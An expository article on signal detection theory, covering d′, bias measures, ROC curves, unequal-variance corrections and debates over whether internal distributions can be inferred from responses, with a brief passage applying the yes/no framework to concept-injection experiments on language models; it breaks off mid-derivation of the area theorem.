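# Can d′ be validated from behaviour alone? Signal detection measures of internal discrimination in people and language models

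## How signal detection theory turns responses into a sensitivity score

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. It applies whenever an observer has to tell two kinds of input apart and sometimes gets it wrong, as when a listener decides whether a faint tone sounded or a radiologist decides whether an X-ray shows disease. Its best-known measure, d′ (read "d-prime"), scores how well the observer separates the two kinds of input, separately from any general tendency to favour one answer. Researchers calculate d′ from the observer's answers alone, but they usually interpret it as a measurement of something inside the observer that they cannot see.

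### The yes/no task

In a yes/no task, the experimenter presents a signal, such as a quiet tone in background hiss, on some trials and only the background on the others. After each trial, the observer answers "yes" or "no" to whether there was a signal. The hit rate, H, is the share of signal trials on which the observer answers "yes", and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of no-signal trials on which they do. The rates of misses ("no" on a signal trial) and correct rejections ("no" on a no-signal trial) are 1 − H and 1 − F, so they add no information.

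A hit rate depends on both a person's ability to detect the signal and their willingness to say "yes". A deaf listener who answers "yes" on every trial has a perfect hit rate, and only the false-alarm rate, which is also 1, distinguishes them from someone who hears every signal. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe less extreme cases. Hypnosis sometimes improves recall but also increases false recollections, so the extra hits could come from better memory or from a greater willingness to report uncertain memories. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to call an item faulty, so reducing eye strain would not solve the problem.

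### The internal response and the criterion

Signal detection theory assumes that every trial produces a single number inside the observer, called the internal response. This number might represent how loud a tone seemed or how familiar a face felt. The observer answers "yes" if it exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a behaviour checklist. The score, which is observable, serves as the internal response, and 10 is the criterion. In a listening experiment, only the listener has access to the corresponding number, so the experimenter has to work backwards from the answers.

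The internal response varies from trial to trial even when the experimenter presents the same thing each time. Landy explains in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* that some of this variation comes from outside, such as the random number of photons reaching the eye from a dim light, and some from inside, because nerve cells respond differently to identical stimuli. Signal trials and no-signal trials therefore each have a distribution of internal responses. The signal distribution is higher on average, but the two overlap, which causes errors. A hiss-only trial that happens to seem loud produces a false alarm, and a tone that happens to seem faint produces a miss.

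The observer's answers can change with the position of the criterion, which is the observer's bias, or with the separation of the distributions, which is the observer's sensitivity. Lowering the criterion increases both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and raising it reduces both. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the distributions overlap less.

### The formulas for d′ and c

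Calculating d′ requires the equal-variance model, which assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation. This assumption fails in some tasks, and it cannot be tested with only a single hit rate and false-alarm rate.

The scale of the internal response is arbitrary, since shifting or stretching it would leave every answer the same. We can therefore give the no-signal distribution a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signal distribution then also has a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is d′, the sensitivity score. Let k be the criterion on this scale, and let z(p) be the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution lies.

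A share F of the no-signal distribution lies above the criterion, which fixes where the criterion is:

k = −z(F)

A share H of the signal distribution also lies above it, which fixes how far the signal mean is from the criterion:

d′ − k = z(H)

Adding the two lines gives the formula for sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The standard measure of bias, c, is the distance from the criterion to the midpoint between the two means, which is at d′/2:

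c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A c of zero means no leaning either way. Negative values mean a leaning towards "yes", positive values a leaning towards "no".

Suppose a listener hears 100 trials with a tone in hiss and 100 with hiss alone, and answers "yes" on 80 of the first and 15 of the second. The hit rate H is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.15, so z(H) is 0.84, z(F) is −1.04, and d′, the difference between them, is about 1.88. The criterion lies 1.04 standard deviations above the average hiss-only trial and 0.84 below the average tone trial, so there is little bias (c = 0.10). A more cautious listener says "yes" on only 59 of the tone trials and 5 of the hiss-only trials. Percent correct drops from 82.5 to 77, even though d′ is almost unchanged at 1.87. The main difference is in c, which rises to 0.71. If the equal-variance model is right, the two listeners hear equally well and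 differ in how much evidence they require before saying "yes".

Published values of c need care because conventions differ. Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning. Landy measures the criterion from the no-signal mean instead of the midpoint. In his example, an observer makes 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials, which gives d′ = 1.17 and a criterion of 0.385. Measured from the midpoint, the same data give c = −0.20. A reader who mistook 0.385 for c would conclude that the observer leans towards "no", when the observer actually leans mildly towards "yes".

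The best place for an observer's criterion can be away from the midpoint. Landy derives the best placement from how common signals are and how serious each kind of error is. If both errors are equally serious, the criterion that yields the most correct answers lies above the midpoint by ln[P(no signal)/P(signal)]/d′. For a listener with d′ = 1.88 and a tone on only one trial in ten, that is 1.17 standard deviations. With this criterion, the ideal listener would miss most of the tones, with a hit rate of about 0.41 and a false-alarm rate under 0.02, but d′ would still be 1.88. Real people typically move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

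### ROC curves, the area under them, and forced choice

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots an observer's hit rate (H) against the false-alarm rate (F) as the criterion changes. Both rates are 0 when the criterion is so high that the observer never says "yes", and both rise to 1 as the criterion falls. An observer with no sensitivity stays on the diagonal, where H equals F. As sensitivity grows, the curve bends towards the top left corner, where there are many hits and few false alarms. Experimenters can collect several points on the curve by changing the payoffs or the share of signal trials from block to block. It is quicker to ask observers to rate how confident they are that a signal was present. On a four-step scale, the experimenter can count only the top step as "yes", then the top two, then the top three, which gives three points from one set of trials.

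The area under this curve, the AUC (or AUROC), summarises it in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial produces a higher internal response than a randomly chosen no-signal trial. Under the equal-variance model, it is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below d′/√2. For the listener with d′ = 1.88, the AUC is about 0.91.

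In a forced-choice task, the observer gets both inputs on every trial, side by side or one after the other, and says which one was the signal. The observer can't lean towards "yes" because "yes" is not an available answer. If the observer picks whichever input produced the larger internal response, the expected share of correct picks equals the AUC. The listener who got 82.5% right in the yes/no task should therefore get about 91% right in forced choice, with no change in sensitivity, because each trial now supplies two internal responses to compare. Landy notes that people often favor one of the two intervals, so the task is not entirely free of bias, though psychologists often describe it that way.

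### When a rate is 0 or 1

The d′ formula breaks down if an observer makes no false alarms or no misses, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite. This happens when the signal is easy to detect, the criterion is extreme, or there are few trials. Researchers use two main corrections. The 1/(2N) rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind that rate, and leaves other rates unchanged. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any of them is zero. When the rates are moderate, the log-linear rule barely changes d′, which falls from 1.17 to 1.15 in Landy's example.

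The choice of correction matters a good deal when hit or false-alarm rates are extreme. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated thousands of experiments with observers whose true d′ he had set. One observer had a d′ of 1 and said "yes" on 95% of no-signal trials. Its true hit rate was about 0.996, so most runs of 100 trials contained no misses and needed a correction. Under the 1/(2N) rule, the average estimate was 0.56 with 100 trials and 0.95 with 400. For a strict observer with a true d′ of 3, the same rule overestimated d′, averaging 3.12, while the log-linear rule averaged 2.98. Hautus found the log-linear rule less biased overall, and its errors were always underestimates.

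Either rule also puts a ceiling on the score. Under the 1/(2N) rule, an observer who makes no errors in N trials of each kind gets the maximum d′ of 2·z(1 − 1/(2N)), which is 3.92 for 20 trials of each kind, 5.15 for 100 and 6.58 for 1,000. Two observers who make no errors can thus get very different scores because one completed more trials. A score at the ceiling means only that the observer made no errors in that many trials, and the true value could be higher or lower.

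### Where the theory came from

The idea of a noisy internal quantity goes back to Gustav Fechner, whose book on psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, came out in 1860. Someone who repeatedly lifts two slightly different weights will sometimes judge the lighter one to be heavier. Fechner treated each sensation of heaviness as an average plus a random error, so the frequency of these mistakes shows how far apart the two average sensations are, in units of the error's standard deviation. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, credits him with the first theory to apply the normal distribution of errors to human judgment, and notes that response bias was added later.

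Signal detection theory arrived in the 1950s, when mathematicians and engineers were working on the detection of signals in noisy channels. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied it to people watching for lights against a uniformly lit background. They worked out what form the data from yes/no and forced-choice experiments should take, and presented experiments supporting the theory's internal consistency. David Green and John Swets published the standard textbook in 1966, and by 1999 Stanislaw and Todorov reported over 2,000 references to it. The theory has long been used beyond perception, and Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, presents it as a framework for any judgment based on noisy, imperfect evidence.

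### What the score is supposed to measure

Signal detection theory posits an internal response, but the data are only yes and no answers. What would show that d′ measures the distance between two distributions inside the observer, rather than just restating the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) in other units?

In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (1961), Wilson Tanner, one of the founders of signal detection theory, compared the quantities in his models to force and gravity, which physicists measure only through their effects. He wrote that infinitely many models fit any finite set of data equally well, and that later data can eliminate a model but never confirm it. He had fitted human detection data with a model in which the observer's imperfect memory for the signal limited performance. He warned physiologists who might look for this "memory" in the nervous system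 that the concept came from the model, not from the data.

Tanner also made an early comparison between d′ calculated from nerve activity and d′ calculated from behaviour. The physiologist Richard Fitzhugh had counted nerve impulses from a cat's eye after flashes of different brightness and calculated d′ from the counts. It rose roughly in proportion to the intensity of the flash. In the visual experiments of Tanner's group, d′ calculated from observers' answers rose at least as fast as the square of the intensity. Tanner suggested that his observers were unsure when and where the flash would come, and that this uncertainty might enter in the brain, after the eye's response. He may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence because it sets cat nerves against the answers of human observers. It does illustrate that the same formula can give different sensitivities when applied at two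 points between stimulus and answer.

Much confusion about d′ comes from conflating three claims that it might support. The most modest is that the observer discriminates between inputs in its responses, meaning that its answers depend on which input was presented. Hit and false-alarm rates provide direct evidence about this claim, and a difference between them over enough trials establishes it.

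The claim that information is present inside the observer goes further, because it requires some internal state to differ between signal and no-signal trials. If the answers discriminate between these trials, some information must have passed from input to answer, but we cannot tell from the answers which state carried it or whether that state varies as the equal-variance model requires. Internal states can also carry information that the answers do not reflect. For example, a person's retina may respond quite differently to two flashes even though the person says "no" to both.

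An observer's awareness of a difference involves more than the difference affecting their answers. A person who feels that they are only guessing may still guess better than chance.

Language models, the programs that produce text in AI chatbots, are unusual observers because an experimenter can look at their internal states and change them. While a model processes an input, each layer of its neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which a researcher with access to the model can record on every trial. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from those activations, such as whether the input text is in French. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information, whether or not the model uses it in its answers. In concept injection, the researcher instead changes the activations by adding a vector (a list of numbers)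 that represents a concept, such as "ocean", and then asks the model whether it notices anything. This is a yes/no task in which the signal is inside the observer. A "yes" after an injection is a hit, and a "yes" on a sham trial, where the researcher asks the same questions but alters nothing, is a false alarm. The formulas for d′ and c stay the same, but the researcher also knows what happened inside the model on each trial and can investigate whether the "yes" depended on it.

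## What one hit rate and one false-alarm rate leave undetermined

The formulas for d′ and c convert a hit rate, H, and a false-alarm rate, F, into estimates of separation and criterion. Any two rates between 0 and 1 correspond to exactly one separation and one criterion, so the equal-variance model fits them perfectly, even if the observer's internal responses look nothing like two normal distributions with the same spread. A single pair of rates therefore can't test the model, and the estimate of d′ depends on assuming that the model is right.

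A very different model fits equally well. Suppose the observer has no graded internal response, and either detects what is there with certainty or guesses. Let p be the share of trials on which detection succeeds, the same for signal and no-signal trials, and let g be the probability of guessing "yes" on the rest. Then:

H = p + (1 − p)g

F = (1 − p)g

Subtracting the second line from the first gives p = H − F. The listener with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15 had a d′ of 1.88. Under the all-or-none model, the same listener detects 65% of the tones and guesses "yes" on 43% of the trials where detection fails.

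Both accounts match the data exactly, but they predict different hit rates if the listener becomes more cautious. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05, the equal-variance model predicts a hit rate of 0.59 and the all-or-none model predicts 0.70. Any comparison between observers with different false-alarm rates depends on a prediction like this, because we have to estimate who would score more hits if their false-alarm rates were equal.

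### Tim and John

In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) use two invented people, Tim and John, to show how wrong the prediction can be. Each studies 1,000 objects, then sees them again along with 1,000 new ones and calls each object "old" (the equivalent of "yes") or "new". Tim makes 900 hits and 500 false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.28. John makes 800 hits and 150 false alarms, for a d′ of 1.88, so he seems to have the better memory.

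Tim is invented, so Brady and colleagues can assign each object one of six levels of memory strength. We can then work out how Tim would answer with any criterion. The d′ values below follow from Brady and colleagues' counts.

| Weakest memory that Tim calls "old" | Hits per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely strong | 200 | 25 | 1.12 |
| Very strong | 700 | 50 | 2.17 |
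| Fairly strong | 850 | 100 | 2.32 |
| Fairly weak (the criterion he used) | 900 | 500 | 1.28 |
| Very weak | 950 | 750 | 0.97 |

If Tim had called only his fairly strong or stronger memories "old", he would have had more hits than John and fewer false alarms. His ROC curve is above John's at every false-alarm rate, so he has the better memory. We could not have inferred this from his original hit and false-alarm rates. From those rates, both the equal-variance model and the all-or-none model predict a hit rate of 0.50 at a false-alarm rate of 0.10, but his actual hit rate there is 0.85.

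The reversal is much larger than we should expect in practice. To see why, plot z(H) against z(F) instead of H against F, which gives the z-ROC. If both distributions are normal, the z-ROC is a straight line, and its slope is the standard deviation of the no-signal distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. The equal-variance model requires a slope of 1. Between Tim's original criterion and the "fairly strong" one, z(F) changes by 1.28 and z(H) by only 0.25, a slope of about 0.19. With normal distributions, that would mean that memory strength varied about five times as much among old objects as among new ones. (Tim's five points do not lie on any straight line, so no pair of normal distributions would produce them all.)

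*Stop using d′ and start using da*, a two-part study of memory measures by Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein, reports that the slope averages about 0.8 in real recognition experiments and is as low as 0.5 for some participants. If Tim's slope were 0.8, moving to a false-alarm rate of 0.10 would raise his d′ from 1.28 to only 1.54, which is still below John's. For Tim to match John at John's false-alarm rate, the slope would have to be as low as 0.42. Brady and colleagues say that they abstracted the numbers from a real memory task, but the example shows only that a reversal is possible, not how often one happens. An ordinary slope could reverse the order of two observers whose d′ values are closer together than Tim's and John's.

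### Unequal variances and dₐ

We have good reasons to expect the signal distribution to be wider than the noise distribution. In a memory experiment, people study some items more attentively than others, so studying makes memory strength more variable as well as higher on average. In vision, nerve cells that fire more also tend to fire more variably, so a stimulus that raises the average response would also increase its spread.

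We can work out what this does to d′. Give the no-signal distribution a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, as before, and let the signal distribution have mean μ and standard deviation σ. With the criterion at k:

z(F) = −k

z(H) = (μ − k)/σ

The usual formula for d′ then gives:

z(H) − z(F) = μ/σ + k(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is 1, the last term is zero and d′ equals μ wherever the criterion is. If σ is 1.25, which corresponds to a slope of 0.8, d′ rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation that the observer raises the criterion, although neither distribution has changed. If σ is 1.5, it rises by about 0.33. In both cases d′, which is meant to separate sensitivity from bias, depends partly on bias, and strict observers look more sensitive than lenient ones.

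The measure dₐ ("d-sub-a") allows for the difference in spread. It divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations:

dₐ = μ / √[(1 + σ²)/2]

When σ is 1, dₐ equals d′. For any σ, the earlier formula for the AUC holds with dₐ in place of d′. For an observer with μ = 1.5 and σ = 1.25, dₐ is 1.33 at every criterion, while d′ is 1.20 when the criterion is at the no-signal mean and 1.50 when it is at the signal mean.

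Calculating dₐ requires a value for σ. The unequal-variance model has three unknowns (μ, σ and k), but one hit rate and one false-alarm rate give only two equations. Estimating σ therefore requires at least one more point on the ROC curve, and in practice researchers collect several.

### How large the error is in visual detection

In *Correcting for Unequal Variance in Signal Detection Models Using Response Time*, Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026) reanalysed eleven existing datasets in which people reported whether a visual target was present. They estimated σ for each person twice, once from confidence ratings and once from response times, assuming for the latter that a fast answer reflects stronger evidence than a slow one. Counting only the fastest "yes" answers as "yes" imitates a strict criterion, and relaxing the cut-off in steps gives more points on the ROC curve.

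The average σ was 1.52 from confidence and 1.43 from response times, so target-present trials were clearly more variable. The average d′ was 1.85, which is 29% higher than the average dₐ from confidence (1.43) and 36% higher than the average dₐ from response times (1.36). The overestimate was larger for people with stricter criteria, as the formula predicts. It correlated significantly with c in ten of the eleven datasets when dₐ came from confidence, and in all eleven when dₐ came from response times.

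Unequal variance may not account for the whole gap. Confidence and response time are imperfect indicators of the internal response, and an ROC curve built from imperfect indicators is lower than the true one. Miyoshi and colleagues acknowledge that this helps to explain why dₐ came out lower. The 29% and 36% are differences between two estimates, and the true sensitivity could lie between them. The link with the criterion is harder to explain this way. It also matters more for research because it can distort comparisons between people, which an error of the same size for everyone would not do.

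A lenient criterion can reduce d′ to zero even when the observer is sensitive to the stimulus. Miyoshi and colleagues describe an observer with a σ of 1.5 and a true dₐ of 0.39, whose measured d′ is zero if the criterion is low enough. By the formula above, that happens when the observer says "yes" on about 84% of trials of both kinds. Researchers who use d′ to test whether a stimulus affected the observer would conclude that it didn't.

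The error also distorts comparisons between tasks. The equal-variance assumption is more plausible when people judge whether a pattern moves up or down than when they judge whether a pattern is present, because upward and downward patterns are similar in strength. The d′ values from the two tasks can therefore differ because of the assumption alone. This matters for research on blindsight, in which people or animals with brain damage seem able to discriminate patterns that they fail to detect.

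### Why percent correct, H − F and A′ do not avoid the problem

Researchers who distrust the assumptions behind d′ often turn to simpler scores, but these also rest on assumptions, which the formulas make harder to see. Swets, co-author of the 1966 textbook on signal detection theory, argued that every analysis of such data depends on a model.

In the all-or-none model, H − F is the share of trials on which detection succeeds, so it measures sensitivity if that model is right. With equal numbers of signal and no-signal trials, the proportion correct is ½ + (H − F)/2, which is H − F on another scale. Using percent correct to measure sensitivity therefore implicitly assumes the all-or-none model. Suppose a listener becomes more cautious and drops from 82.5% to 77% correct with the same d′. The drop reflects a change in criterion under the equal-variance model, but poorer detection under the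 all-or-none model.

A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point. Its inventors proposed it in 1964 as a measure free of assumptions about the distributions. Levi and colleagues explain that later work showed it does imply particular distributions, whose shape changes with the observer's sensitivity. The table compares these scores for Tim and John, along with the diagnosticity ratio, H/F, which researchers have used in eyewitness studies.

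| Measure | What has to be true for it to be independent of the criterion | Tim | John | Tim with the "fairly strong" criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | Normal distributions with equal spread | 1.28 | 1.88 | 2.32 |
| H − F | All-or-none detection | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Percent correct | All-or-none detection | 70 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| A′ | Distributions whose shape changes with sensitivity | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
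| H/F | Hits rise in fixed proportion to false alarms | 1.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |

John is ahead of Tim on all five measures, but Tim is ahead on all five once he changes his criterion. Researchers often check a result against several measures, but here the agreement would only have made them more confident in the wrong answer.

For decades, studies using the diagnosticity ratio favoured police lineups that show witnesses one face at a time over those that show all the faces together, and many police departments changed their procedures as a result. But the ratio rises steeply as witnesses become more cautious, even when they are no better at recognising faces. When researchers, including one of Brady's co-authors, compared whole ROC curves instead, they found that showing the faces together was at least as good and possibly better.

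A similar doubt applies to research on visual working memory, the short-term store for things just seen. Researchers often multiply H − F by the number of items on display and treat the result as the number of items a person can hold. H − F requires a straight ROC line, but experiments usually produce curves, and the two differ most when the false-alarm rate is below 0.1. Brady and colleagues reanalysed data from 3,849 people and found that 73.4% had false-alarm rates in this range. Some apparent differences in memory capacity, and perhaps part of their correlation with intelligence, may therefore reflect differences in caution.

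H − F and d′ can lead to different conclusions even when nobody's criterion is biased. Suppose practice changes one group's hit and false-alarm rates from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.70 and 0.30, and another group's from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.90 and 0.10, so that c is always zero. H − F rises by 0.20 in both groups, so practice seems to help them equally. But d′ rises by 0.54 in the first group and 0.88 in the second, so practice seems to help the better group more. We cannot tell from these rates alone which conclusion is right.

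### False findings when criteria differ

To estimate how often an experimenter would be misled, researchers can simulate two conditions that differ only in the criterion. A standard significance test should then give a significant difference in sensitivity about 5% of the time, by chance. In 2008, Rotello and colleagues found much higher rates for the common measures in such simulations, reaching 100% in some cases. Levi and colleagues, including Rotello, repeated and extended the work, running 10,000 simulated experiments for each of 1,476 combinations of settings.

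Each simulated participant had the same internal responses in both conditions and only the criteria differed, so any significant difference in measured sensitivity was a false finding. The rate of false findings stayed near 5% for d′ when the distributions were normal with equal spread, and for H − F when they were rectangular, which is equivalent to the all-or-none model. Otherwise, d′, H − F and A′ all produced false findings too often. With a z-ROC slope of 0.8, 100 participants and 256 trials per condition, d′ produced one in nearly every experiment. More data raised the rate, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect a small difference, including one created by the measure. Such a finding would also replicate reliably.

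dₐ, with the slope estimated separately for each participant, stayed near 5% for normal distributions of equal or unequal spread. It did worse with rectangular distributions, and also when there were many participants with few trials each, since the slope estimates were then imprecise.

These simulations assume that the distributions have a certain shape. To find out what happens with real memories, Levi and colleagues recruited 1,485 people online and analysed 960, excluding those who were inattentive, close to chance or used too few steps of the confidence scale. Each person studied two lists of 63 words. Half of the 126 words in each test were old, but the instructions asked for about 30% "old" answers in one test and about 70% in the other. People compromised, answering "old" 40.6% and 60% of the time. The ROC curves for the two conditions overlapped, suggesting equal memory, and the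 average slope was 0.799.

Levi and colleagues then divided the 960 people at random into smaller "experiments". They did this 5,000 times for each sample size and counted how often each measure showed a significant difference in memory between the two tests.

| Participants per experiment | dₐ | d′ | A′ | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 12.1% | 14.3% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 23.7% | 21.9% | 27.0% |
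| 96 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| 192 | 14.6% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 85.5% |

The figures for dₐ also rise with sample size, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Levi and colleagues that the evidence for its validity is "unassailable". They attribute the rise to imprecise slopes and suggest a stricter significance threshold for large samples. But every small experiment drew on the same 960 people, who may have happened to remember slightly better in one condition. Larger samples would detect that real difference more often, which could also explain the rise. The data cannot separate the two explanations. But neither explains the gap between 14.6% and 79.0%, because both figures come from the same answers by the same people.

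### The case for d′, and what to use instead

d′ rests on an explicit assumption that is standard in much of statistics, namely that the distributions are normal with equal variances. Researchers who reject d′ because of this assumption usually end up with a measure whose assumptions are less visible and no more plausible. Most ROC curves from memory experiments are curved, as d′ implies, although they are also lopsided, which is inconsistent with equal variances. Brady and colleagues therefore recommend d′ as the default when a study has already collected only "old" and "new" answers. The false-finding rates give this recommendation little support, since d′ had a slightly higher rate than A′ in the experiment with real participants. The curve shape that d′ assumes is a better approximation, but it may still be wrong by enough to matter.

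For new studies, the simplest remedy is forced choice. Brady and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials for Tim and John that each paired an old object with a new one. Tim was right 87.8% of the time and John 78.9%, so the test ranked them correctly without assuming anything about the distributions. The usual measures of forced-choice performance rise and fall together, so switching between them cannot reverse a ranking. The method depends on people comparing the two items, but in one experiment with pairs of words, some participants seemed to judge the left-hand word and ignore the other. Experimenters can randomise the positions and check that people choose each side about equally often.

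Forced choice doesn't help when the question is about a single item, as when a witness must be free to say that the culprit is not in the lineup. Confidence ratings suit these cases because people can rate one item at a time. When Brady and colleagues fitted the equal-variance model to whole ROC curves instead of single points, Tim's d′ was 1.70 and John's was 1.07, which is the right order even though the model was wrong. Using ratings requires assuming that people's confidence follows the internal response, and even a complete ROC curve does not fully determine the distributions behind it. None of these formulas allows for a criterion that varies from trial to trial, either.

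Response times are useful when ratings are impractical, for example with young children or animals. Miyoshi and colleagues found that dₐ from response times correlated closely with dₐ from confidence ratings across people (0.88 on average), partly because both used the same yes/no answers. The correlation for σ was only 0.45, so response times are a weaker guide to how unequal the variances are in a particular person.

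If all that exists is one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per person, researchers can still check how much a conclusion depends on the missing information. Brady and colleagues suggest recalculating dₐ with a range of plausible values for σ. In terms of the z-ROC slope s, which is 1/σ, the formula is:

dₐ = √[2/(1 + s²)] · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

With a slope of 0.8 for both men, this gives 1.42 for Tim and 1.85 for John, so John still scores higher. A researcher with only the original data would have had good reason to rank John above Tim, but would have been wrong because Tim's memories did not follow the usual pattern.

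## What a full ROC curve settles and what it cannot

A full ROC curve would have shown that Tim remembered more than John, but it would not have revealed either one's internal distributions. Infinitely many pairs of distributions produce the same curve, so more trials would not show which pair is correct.

### Stretching the internal axis

Let X be the internal response on a trial and k the criterion, so that the observer answers "yes" when X is greater than k. Let g be any strictly increasing function, meaning one that may stretch or squeeze the axis but never changes which of two values is larger. Then:

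X > k exactly when g(X) > g(k)

Suppose another observer's internal response is g(X) whenever the original observer's is X, and its criterion is g(k) instead of k. The two observers answer "yes" on exactly the same trials, so they have the same hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). This holds for every k, so their ROC curves are identical. James Egan set out the argument in a 1975 textbook on ROC analysis.

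In *Latent mnemonic strengths are latent*, a 2010 paper on recognition memory, Rouder, Pratte and Morey work through an example with two normal distributions of memory strength. New words have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and studied words have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Taking the exponential of every value gives both distributions long right-hand tails. Alternatively, they transform every value X into Φ(2X/3), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This "inverse-probit" version puts all the internal responses between 0 and 1. Rouder and colleagues point out that it could describe a quantity with a floor and a ceiling, such as the firing rate of a nerve cell.

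The table compares the three versions. The AUC and the distances between the means follow from the distributions that Rouder and colleagues chose.

| | Normal | Exponential | Inverse-probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.67 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hit rate (H) | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Standard deviation for new words ÷ that for studied words | 0.8 | 0.11 | 1.1 |
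| Distance between means, in standard deviations for new words | 1.5 | 3.8 | 1.25 |

The normal and inverse-probit criteria agree only by coincidence. On the normal axis, 25% of new words and 74.5% of studied words fall above the criterion. Taking exponentials changes every value, including the criterion, but the same words stay above it.

Memory researchers usually find z-ROC slopes of about 0.8. The slope is a fact about people's answers, but the claim that memory strength varies 25% more among studied words than among new ones is true only on the axis that makes both distributions normal. On the exponential axis, studied words vary almost nine times as much as new ones, and on the inverse-probit axis they vary slightly less than new ones. The finding that visual responses vary more when a target is present also depends on the choice of axis.

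### What does not depend on the axis

The AUC depends only on how often a signal trial produces a higher internal response than a noise trial. Applying an increasing function to the response axis doesn't change which of two responses is higher, so the AUC describes the observer's performance on the task regardless of which of these axes we choose.

The ordering of two ROC curves is equally secure if they don't cross. Rouder and colleagues suggest that memory researchers should study such orderings instead of estimating variances. Suppose people study some words for longer than others. If a higher proportion of the longer-studied words exceeds any given level of memory strength, their ROC curve will be higher at every false-alarm rate. The curves could cross if the longer-studied words included both the strongest memories and the weakest. A theory with a single memory process would need to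 be quite complex to explain that, so regular crossings would be evidence for two processes. When curves cross, which condition produced better memory depends on the false-alarm rate we care about.

A full curve rules out some pairs of distributions. Suppose internal responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on no-signal trials, and evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 on signal trials. A criterion of 1 then gives 50% hits and no false alarms, which no pair of normal distributions can produce. We could stretch the axis to make the no-signal distribution normal, but that would leave no value for signal responses above 1. In general, we can give the no-signal distribution any continuous shape, and the ROC curve then determines the signal distribution. The curve therefore constrains how the two distributions relate to each other, but not the shape of either one alone.

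Researchers can still use d′ and dₐ (the version that allows for unequal spread) to summarise how well an observer's responses separate the inputs. When the ROC curve has the form that two normal distributions would produce, dₐ is the AUC on a different scale. Interpreting dₐ as a distance inside the observer also requires choosing an internal axis, which the responses do not determine.

### Can confidence ratings fix the axis?

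Laura Mickes, John Wixted and Peter Wais argued in 2007 that ratings could reveal the spread of memory strength without assuming normality. They asked 14 people to rate words from 1 (sure new) to 20 (sure old). The ratings had a standard deviation of 4.14 for new words and 5.01 for studied words, a ratio of 0.826. The z-ROC slope from the same data was 0.833. Because the two figures could easily have differed, the researchers took the match as evidence that the slope measures the ratio of spreads.

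Rouder and colleagues object that the standard deviation of the ratings is meaningful only if the steps of the scale are equal, so that going from 14 to 15 requires the same increase in memory strength as going from 4 to 5. They built a model in which memory strength has almost the same spread for new and studied words (a ratio of 0.99) but the steps of the rating scale are uneven. This model predicts exactly the same ratings as an unequal-variance model with a z-ROC slope of 0.8.

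Wixted and Mickes (2010), in *Useful scientific theories are useful*, accept that ROC data alone cannot distinguish between axes related by an increasing function, but reply that the match between slope and ratings is additional evidence, and that other distributions fail to reproduce it. When they fitted exponentials of normal distributions to the ROC curve, the estimated ratio of standard deviations was 0.18, far below the 0.83 in the ratings. When they gave the inverse-probit model the means and standard deviations of the ratings, it predicted a slope of 0.751, while the normal model predicted 0.826, much closer to the observed 0.833. The normal model also did better in two further experiments.

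This comparison assumes that people space the 20 steps roughly evenly along the internal axis. Wixted and Mickes argue that allowing uneven steps gives a rival model extra free parameters, which counts against it. That is a fair reason to prefer the normal model as the simplest description of the ROC curve and the ratings together. But steps that are even on the normal axis are uneven on the exponential axis, so whether they are evenly spaced depends on which axis we choose. Wixted and Mickes themselves note that taking exponentials of the ratings would restore the match for the exponential version. They have found that when people use a rating scale, the steps are roughly even on the axis that makes both distributions normal. This gives researchers a reason to choose that axis, although Rouder and colleagues say no such reason can exist. The choice is still a convention, and the AUC is the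 same on either axis.

### The area theorem

Even if the axis is a convention, signal detection theory makes claims that responses could refute, because it links performance in different tasks. Green's area theorem, from the 1960s, states that the proportion correct in a two-alternative forced-choice task equals the area under the yes/no ROC curve.

To see why, suppose that the no-signal input on a forced-choice trial produces an internal response of x. The observer chooses correctly if the signal produces a response above x. The probability of this is the hit rate that the same observer would have in a yes/no task with the criterion at x, which we can write as H(x). Overall accuracy is the average of H(x) over all the no-signal responses that might occur. If f(x) is the density of the no-signal distribution:

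P(correct) = ∫ H(x) f(x) dx

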